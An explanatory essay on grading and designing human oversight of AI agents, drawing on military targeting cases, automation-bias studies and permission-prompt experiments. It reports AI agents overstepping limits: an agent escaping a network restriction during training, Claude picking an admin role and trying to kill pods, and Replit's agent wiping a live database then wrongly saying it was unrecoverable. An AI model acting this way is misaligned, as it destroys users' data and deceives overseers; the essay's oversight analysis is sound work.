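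IMDA adapts these roles into four levels of human involvement and also grades the agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. One of its illustrations is a software agent that can read any file without asking but cannot change files or reach outside systems. Another agent can browse the web and change files, but a person approves each step. The second agent can delete files if its reviewer carelessly approves a step, while the first cannot delete anything. The loop labels alone would make the first agent look less safe, because nobody approves its actions.

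Extra levels make a scale harder to use consistently. In Singapore's version, an agent at the "collaborate" level needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. At the next level it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Two managers could easily place the same agent on different levels. The same name can also mean different things on different scales. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scale has an off switch, whereas at the observer level in Singapore's version, the agent needs no approval and someone may audit its actions later. An observer who is watching and can switch the agent off is on the loop, while one who only reads an audit is out of it.

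It is simpler to keep the three loop terms, add "not permitted" for actions like the security changes at Dayos, and describe the finer details in words. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes specifying four things: when a person gets involved, which person, the kind of involvement, and the channel the request arrives through. "The shift manager approves refunds above $50 in the staff app" covers all four. A fifth detail, suggested by the 1978 scale, is what happens if nobody answers.

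Two of Cheng and Cheng's suggestions need caution. Calling in a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold helps when the agent is uncertain, but an agent that is following a hidden instruction may be entirely confident. They also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may be a sign that those actions could be safe to automate, but the approvals are not evidence of safety if the reviewers weren't reading what they approved.

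### When an approval is worth its cost

An approval step takes time but prevents some harm, so a shop can compare the two. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if the harmful action goes ahead. Let d be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and c the cost of one review, including the delay.

Without a review, the average loss per action is p × L. With one, a harmful action goes ahead only if the reviewer misses it, so the average loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, and the shop also pays c. The difference between the two losses is p × d × L, so approval pays when

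p × d × L > c

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent's action causes harm once in 10,000 times, at a cost of $50,000 each time. A review takes one minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour, or $0.50. A perfect reviewer (d = 1) saves an average of $5.00 per action, ten times the cost of the review, so a reviewer must catch 10 percent of harmful actions to break even. One who catches 13.6 percent saves $0.68 per action, which is more than the review costs. One who catches 5 percent saves $0.25, half of what the review costs.

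The result depends heavily on the catch rate, d, which the shop has to measure. The shop can also try to raise d. If spending two minutes per review ($1.00) raised it to 50 percent, the review would save $2.50, for a net gain of $1.50, compared with $0.18 for the one-minute reviewer who catches 13.6 percent. Adding reviews elsewhere can lower d, because people who answer many prompts give each one less attention. A review that pays for itself on its own may therefore make other reviews less effective.

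The value of p is often little better than a guess. An organization that has logged 10,000 such actions without harm can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000 with the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, even the reviewer who catches 5 percent saves $0.75 and is worth having.

The inequality also leaves out the harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. If the reviewer refuses 1 in 100 of them, and each refusal costs $20 in extra work and annoyed customers, the average cost of a review rises by about $0.20. The total is then $0.70, which is more than the $0.68 that a review saves at a catch rate of 13.6 percent.

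Some losses, such as the exposure of a customer's medical details, have no sensible price, and a law may require human oversight regardless of the calculation. An average is also a poor guide for a business that would close after a single $50,000 loss.

Human review can also deter false claims. A customer who knows that an employee reads large refund claims may never send a false one, even if the employee is inattentive. So if the shop finds that p is low while reviewers are in place and then removes the reviewers, p may rise.

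### Grading a refund agent

The shop that sold the broken kettle has its own customer-service agent, which can issue refunds. Suppose 1 in 50 refund requests shouldn't be paid, an employee reviewing requests catches half of those, and each review costs $0.50. Requiring approval then saves more than it costs for refunds above $50, because the average saving from reviewing a $50 request is 1/50 × 0.5 × $50 = $0.50. These numbers are also invented, but a shop could estimate its own from past claims.

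Someone with a false claim for $200 could stay under a fixed threshold by asking for four refunds of $50, so the shop also needs a cap on the total each customer can receive without approval. Refunds to a different card need approval at any size, because a thief who has taken over a customer's account would ask for one. The agent may never raise its own refund limit, since that would let it change every other refund rule.

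Two of the gradings below depend on details outside the agent's control. The agent can look up orders freely only if the shop's system limits it to the records of the customer who is writing. Courier bookings can be on the loop because an employee usually has some hours to cancel before the collection.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Does it reach outside? | Whose data or money? | Whose request? | Level |
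|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | No | The customer's data | Customer's, within shop policy | Out of the loop |
| Answer a question about returns | It can only send a correction | Yes, to the customer | Nobody's | Customer's, within shop policy | On the loop |
| Book a courier for a return | Yes, until collection | Yes, to the courier | A few dollars of the shop's | Customer's, within shop policy | On the loop |
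| Refund $50 or less to the original card | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes, to the bank | The shop's money | Customer's, within shop policy | Out of the loop, with a cap per customer |
| Refund more than $50 to the original card | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes, to the bank | The shop's money | Customer's; policy requires approval | In the loop |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Unlikely if the claim is false | Yes, to the bank | The shop's money, and perhaps the real customer's | Possibly an impostor's | In the loop |
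| Delete a customer's account | Not once the backups expire | No | The customer's data | Customer's, if the shop has confirmed who is asking | In the loop |
| Raise its own refund limit | The limit, yes; refunds already paid, no | No | The shop's money | Nobody's at the shop | Not permitted |

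## In the loop: a person approves each action

Suppose the shop's refund agent proposes to refund $180 to a card the shop has never seen, so an employee has to approve the payment. The permission prompt can prevent fraud only if the employee is able to judge the request and free to refuse it. To judge it, the employee needs time to open the order and read the customer's messages. The fact that the card is new has to be on the screen or easy to find, and the employee has to recognize it as a possible sign of a stolen account. If the manager ranks staff by how fast refunds go out and questions every refusal, few employees will refuse.

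Having a person in the loop does not guarantee any of these conditions, which is consistent with DiNapoli's objection that the loop terms set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement.

### What the directive requires

The directive's rules on controls, status displays and switching functions on and off are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The Department of Defense suggests making an interface understandable by, for example, showing clearly which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The department also asks for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain.

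The directive also requires the military services to certify that they have trained operators in what a system can do. They must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, officials must verify before its first use that its interface and training have been shown to let people exercise judgment.

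The rule about showing who does what would improve many permission prompts. A button marked "Approve" might mean "pay this customer $180" or "pay, and stop asking about refunds like this one," and the employee should know which. Under the training rule, the shop would teach its staff how people try to fool the agent, as well as where the buttons are.

But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of decisions per hour and no required rate for catching errors. A weapon's interface could satisfy all of these paragraphs even if the operator accepted every suggestion.

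### Automation bias in an aircraft test

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

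Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the taper of the wings and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole plane. In most rounds, they then got advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

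Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent in the middle of the range, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

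But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Most participants were also poor at the task. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Someone who can't tell the planes apart has good reason to take advice. The curve therefore shows how much people rely on an AI adviser, but not how often that reliance leads to a wrong answer.

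*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, analyzed responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

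The cadets were better at identifying planes, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues think military training helps explain the difference between the groups. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their study can't prove it. The two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets already knew more about AI.

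The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 1,592 such trials for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people with five rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, makes 1,560). Many of the apparent rejections may have come from people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

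People sometimes reject good advice. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the same is true of AI agents, people will check an agent less carefully as it improves and be less prepared for the mistakes it still makes.

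### Human checks on targets in Gaza

No lives depended on the answers in these experiments, as they do when people approve AI recommendations in war. The best-known account of that is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its Israeli sister publication Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

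About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found 90 percent of them accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer, B., reported spending "20 seconds" on each suspected junior militant, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the target was a man, and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

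That check could catch only one kind of error. The armed groups had no women, so a female target was probably a mistake by the program. A civilian man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant would pass it. B. also described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and said the army lowered its threshold for attacking on days when Lavender's list ran short.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement published that June and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that inclusion in Lavender is never enough to make someone a target. It said an analyst must identify the target,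 an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the checks varied widely. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a companion program for finding sites to bomb, took from three minutes to five hours. Two people familiar with the work said that the army had once required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without confirming the predictions, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. The IDF replied that its tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

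Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. They cite the Post's investigation, which supports them only in part, because it also describes checks that only confirmed the target was male and strikes with no confirmation. The checks probably differed between units and over time, and outsiders can't tell how often each kind happened. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, likewise argues that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

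Part of the disagreement may arise because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, except on whether Lavender scores people, where they contradict each other.

All the accounts agree that a human was in the loop. If B.'s is correct, automation bias explains only some of what went wrong. Dozens of 20-second checks take less than an hour, so the length of the working day alone didn't force officers to be that quick. The army had decided what they needed to check, and according to +972 Magazine it essentially asked them to treat the program's output as an order. A clearer screen would not have helped an officer whose only task was to listen for a man's voice.

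### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Permission prompts are much easier to study than targeting decisions, because researchers can show someone a dangerous command without running it. For an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

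The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI system, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
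|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone.

Testers got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Some of the drop could also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random.

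Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what the command would do. Others may have trusted the tool, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the study's main weakness. A developer whose own customer records are at risk might read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

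Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures on August 7 in the announcement that automated review would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, starting a week later. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, and if they closely resembled the ones Anthropic designed its reviewer to block, the 89 percent would overstate the reviewer's performance. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

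For these reasons, the 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of the catch rate of a shop's own employees. But the general finding probably still holds. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve more than half of them.

### What approval rates can show

Users approve most of the prompts they see in ordinary work, too. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. It takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that deserve approval.

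An approval rate doesn't show whether a user catches harmful prompts. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 prompts are harmful. A user who refuses only those two approves 99.8 percent, and a user who never reads the prompts approves 100 percent. Someone who approves 97 percent looks more careful than either, but the 30 prompts they refuse in every 1,000 could all be harmless commands they didn't want, and they could have approved both harmful ones. The experiment with the swapped commands is more informative because the researchers knew which prompt the tester should have refused.

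The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that users should have refused. The two figures may also cover different mixes of users, since many people have switched off some of their prompts.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. So people using the same product do read at least some of what it shows them and are willing to say no. But the rejections don't show that users catch dangers, because a developer may reject a plan that solves the wrong problem or uses an unfamiliar tool. Anthropic reports no test in which a plan contained a dangerous step, so how often users would catch one is unknown.

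### A target on radar and a line of text

A fighter pilot with an AIM-120 missile makes a few weighty decisions, each about a plane that the aircraft's radar can show. The pilot may be wrong about whose plane it is, but knows that the missile is supposed to destroy it. Anthropic estimates that developers answering permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. For each one, the developer has to work out from a piece of text what will happen when it runs.

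The text of a command may not show whether it is safe to approve. A command that uploads code to a shared server is routine if the server belongs to the developer's team but causes a leak if the server is public, and the two commands can look almost the same. Another common command, git reset --hard, discards changes that a developer hasn't saved to the project's history. There may be no such changes or a day's worth, so a person has to know the state of the project at that moment to judge the command.

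Two incidents at Anthropic show how much can depend on a technical name or a short instruction. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. A reader would see the problem only if they knew what that role allowed. In another long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (units that run programs on a computer cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. Anthropic's reviewer stopped both actions. A person asked to approve them would have needed to know what was running on those machines.

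Whether human approval works depends more on how many decisions a person has to make, and how well they can see the effects, than on whether the machine carries a weapon. As B. described the job, the officer approving Lavender's selections made dozens of quick decisions a day about people the officer knew mostly as entries in a database. That is closer to answering permission prompts than to flying a fighter. By contrast, the employee who approves a $180 refund can see a name, an amount and a card, and may get only a few such requests in a shift.

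### Making approvals easier to judge

Whoever designs the prompts has some control over both of these. The engineer moving the database doesn't need 140 of them. Copying and comparing tables can run without approval, so the engineer would approve only the plan, the switch to the new server and the deletion of the old tables. With three prompts, the engineer would avoid the late-session decline. That alone wouldn't be enough, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

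Approving a plan lets the engineer consider the whole job, in ordinary language, before anything has happened. The rejection figures suggest that people take this step more seriously. However, a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as the two payroll tables that a colleague stored on the old server during the copying. The deletion therefore still needs its own prompt, which should state the effect in plain words. The engineer could see this message instead of a command containing a server name and a search pattern: "Permanently delete 14 tables from the old server. Twelve are on the list you approved. Two payroll tables are not on the list and have no copy." Few engineers would approve that by accident, and any who did would have seen the relevant facts.

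The program that compares the server with the approved list should also look for copies, then supply those facts. If the agent writes the description instead, it will pass on any misunderstanding of the job, and it may describe the action falsely if it is following a hidden instruction. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't show the agent's explanations to its automated reviewer, because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, as it could a human reviewer.

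The choices the prompt offers matter too. If the only alternative to approving is to abandon three hours of work, the engineer will be tempted to approve. A better prompt would offer to delete the twelve listed tables and keep the other two, or to leave everything in place while the agent finishes the rest of the job.

For the few riskiest decisions, a designer can borrow a feature of the aircraft test, in which participants gave their own answer before they saw the adviser's. The shop could show an employee the order and the customer's messages, ask whether to pay, and only then show the agent's recommendation. According to Kahn and colleagues, research has found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically and verify the machine's output independently.

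This takes longer than clicking a button, so it suits the $180 refund to an unknown card better than the hundredth command of a coding session. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even as it moves most of its users to automated review.

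## On the loop: a person watches and can stop the agent

The database job has only three permission prompts, so the engineer just watches most of the 140 commands. This protects the customer records only if the engineer can stop the agent quickly enough once something goes wrong.

The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon contains a test for this. Operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." The directive attaches no numbers to the phrase, but it implies a comparison of times:

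time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time to unacceptable damage

Once the system begins to do something wrong, time passes while the operator notices, decides to intervene and gives the order, and then while the system stops. A stop button only helps with the last step. The ethical principles that the Department of Defense applies to AI in weapons cover a little more, since they call for systems that can detect unintended consequences and that people can switch off.

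The shop's courier bookings pass the test easily. Suppose an employee checks the bookings every hour, spends five minutes on an odd one and needs ten minutes to cancel it. The employee would then cancel a bad booking within 75 minutes, and the courier usually comes several hours later. Answers to customers are harder to oversee because nobody can stop a message once the agent has sent it, but an employee can still prevent a long run of wrong answers. If the agent gives ten customers an hour the wrong deadline for returns, and the shop can accept having to correct 30 of those messages, the employee has three hours to find the problem and switch the agent off.

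### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air defense crews have far less time. The Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to respond before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires without any input from the crew (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2004). A semi-automatic Patriot therefore has a person in the loop, and an automatic one has a person on the loop as long as the crew is watching and can stop it.

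Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft by mistake during the invasion of Iraq, both returning from missions. The first was a British Tornado, descending toward its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened. The battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the people on board. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

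The summary states that the crew launched the missile, which points to semi-automatic mode, though it doesn't name the mode. It lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The MIT slides report a belief that the shoot-downs happened in automatic mode, but the inquiry is the better source for the Tornado because its members had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

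If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, the case shows the danger of giving people a decision without the means to make it. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practiced more on generic threats than on recognizing false alarms.

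The inquiry concluded that the computer would likely have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, three minutes passed between the wrong classification and the plane's destruction. But if the symbol on the screen had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. An engineer who stops a database agent by mistake usually loses a few minutes of work, so it is reasonable to stop the agent on a weaker suspicion.

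The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, flying back to its carrier on April 2. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery detected the jet, also judged it to be a missile, and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile." The center ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

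It is less clear which mode the battery that fired was in. According to the investigation report, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status." In automatic mode, readying the launchers might have been enough for the system to fire, while in semi-automatic mode someone at the battery would still have had to respond. The wider evidence suggests automatic mode, though it doesn't establish what this battery was doing on April 2. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found the Patriots' operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic." The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine, reports that after the second shoot-down, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, an order that would have made little sense if no crew had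 been using them.

The board called for more operator involvement and control. That would help a crew whose launchers could fire on their own, but the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently already had the final say. Patriot crews were also looking for something very rare. According to SpaceNews, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. If Patriots had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen about ten false missiles and nine real ones. The true error rate is unknown, and many of those flights never came near a battery, but the example shows that about half of a system's alarms can be false even if it rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Someone watching an agent has the same problem when nearly everything the agent does is harmless.

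### What bounds a weapon and what bounds an agent

Even when the operator is too slow to stop a weapon, its physical limits cap the total damage. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute, so it runs empty after roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire. A drone runs out of fuel, and a missile cannot hit anything beyond its range. The cap may still be too high to help, as it was for the Tornado's crew, who were killed by a single missile.

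An agent has few limits of this kind unless someone adds them.

| What limits the damage | Physical weapon | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Rounds in the magazine | None; it can repeat a command as long as it has access |
| Endurance | Fuel or battery | The length of the task, or a budget someone has set |
| Reach | Range | Every system its accounts can open |
| Speed | Rate of fire | The speed of the server, multiplied by the number of copies running |
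| Repair afterward | Slow or impossible | Sometimes quick, if the data still exists elsewhere |

A server can carry out a command in a few milliseconds, long before a person has read it. Copies of an agent make this worse because they can work in parallel. The database agent's three helpers can work on three sets of tables at once, and starting more doesn't require a factory or a crew. The damage would grow several times as fast while the engineer watched one screen.

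Stopping a weapon or an agent doesn't undo the damage it has already done. Records that an agent has deleted, for example, stay deleted. Software has an advantage in the last row of the table, because its owner can often arrange in advance for the damage to be repairable. The owner can also set standing limits, which are restrictions fixed before the agent starts. A cap on deletions limits an agent much as the size of a magazine limits how many rounds a gun can fire.

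### Stopping a deletion in time

Suppose the helper clearing the old server begins deleting live customer records by mistake, at 200 a second. The shop estimates it could rebuild up to 10,000 records from invoices and emails, so it treats any larger loss as unacceptable. The engineer therefore has 10,000 / 200 = 50 seconds to stop it.

The engineer takes 30 seconds to notice the problem, because the helper's commands look much like the ones before them, and another 15 to decide what to do. Halting the helper takes 35 more, a figure OpenAI gave in November 2026 for its own systems. After these 80 seconds, the helper has deleted 16,000 records. The engineer reacted reasonably fast but missed the deadline by half a minute.

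The table shows how the result changes with the setup. In the second and third rows, the alarm goes off after 1,000 deletions, which take five seconds, and the engineer is assumed to see it at once.

| Setup | Notice | Decide | Halt | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 s | 15 s | 35 s | 16,000 |
| With an alarm | 5 s | 15 s | 35 s | 11,000 |
| With an alarm and a one-second halt | 5 s | 15 s | 1 s | 4,200 |
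| Three helpers deleting at once | 30 s | 15 s | 35 s | 48,000 |
| Deletion slowed to 100 records a second | 30 s | 15 s | 35 s | 8,000 |

The alarm alone doesn't give the engineer enough time to stop the deletion, but slowing it down does, even though the engineer reacts no faster. The delay does little harm in a job like this one, since nobody is waiting for the old server to be empty.

The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This is an upper limit for a very large installation, and the stop button in a coding tool may work almost instantly. But if the helper has already started a program that deletes every table, the program can keep running after the model stops writing. The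 engineer's halting time therefore ends when the database stops losing records, which may require closing the program or cutting off its access to the server.

In an incident at OpenAI, stopping the agent took much longer than detecting the problem. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. Wu (2026), in the Beijing News, reports that an automatic monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and people stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the run. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a mechanism that should have shut the run down automatically had failed. An agent deleting 200 records a second could delete 1.8 million in two and a half hours.

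Control Room is built to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. The shop's database agent should likewise stop whenever the engineer's screen loses its connection. The defenders of a base under attack may want its networked guns to keep firing after the operator loses contact, but the shop doesn't need its agent to keep running.

### Making the deletion recoverable

The engineer could also make deletion reversible for a time. Many databases and storage services can mark a record as deleted, hide it from ordinary use and keep it for a set period, such as 30 days, before erasing it. The helper could then hide 16,000 records in 80 seconds without destroying any, and the person watching would have 30 days instead of 50 seconds to prevent permanent loss.

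A shorter deadline remains, because staff can't look up an order while its record is hidden. If the shop can manage without those records for an hour, the engineer has an hour to notice, decide, halt the helper and restore them. Restoring 16,000 records at 500 a second takes only 32 seconds, so the same engineer, with the same reaction time, now passes the test comfortably.

This only works if the agent cannot erase the hidden copies. An agent told to free up space on the old server might well empty the recycle bin too. So the backups need to be somewhere the agent's account cannot reach, and someone needs to have tried restoring from them.

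Recovery can't undo a leak of private information such as a customer's medical details. If even one such leak is unacceptable, the time to unacceptable damage is practically zero, so a person on the loop can't stop the action in time. The action needs approval beforehand, or the agent shouldn't be able to take it. The same applies to a single command that permanently erases a whole database.

### The Replit deletion

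In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote in public posts that he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

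Lemkin was attentive and had been working with the agent for days, posting about it as he went, but the deletion was over before he knew about it. Even noticing within a few seconds would have been too late. The instruction to make no changes was only more text in the model's input, and nothing in the surrounding program prevented the command from running.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. He tried anyway, and it worked because the deletion was recoverable. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data. Someone who has just stopped an agent should check the state of the system directly before relying on the agent's account of what it did.

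Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses during development from live ones. This doesn't help the user stop the agent any faster, but it prevents the most damaging mistake. One incident doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, and smaller ones, such as quietly deleting twelve old rows, would not have made the news.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Most people who use coding agents never have a day like Lemkin's, and their ordinary supervision is better documented. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

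Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced people did so in about 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In military terms, users are moving from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users are still watching, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt.

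That is a reasonable reading, but the figures can't show that the watching works, because nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns contained something the user should have stopped. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had already received enough help. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these categories concern getting the work done. The study also doesn't report how long users took to interrupt after a mistake began, which the stopping test requires.

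The two trends may not describe the same people. Automatic approval is measured as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns, so the users who interrupt most could be the ones who approve by hand. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start than those who gave up after ten. And if experienced users set longer tasks, they have more opportunities to interrupt each turn.

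Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as a sign that the agent needs less help, and the rise in interruptions among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be good news, the number alone is weak evidence of the quality of supervision.

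The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a typical turn would end before the engineer in the deletion example had finished stopping it. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people watch a scrolling screen closely for that long.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. If the agent stops at the right moment, the person watching doesn't have to notice the problem, and no time is lost in halting the agent. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The helper that deletes the wrong table, for example, would have no reason to ask if it had mistaken the table for an old one.

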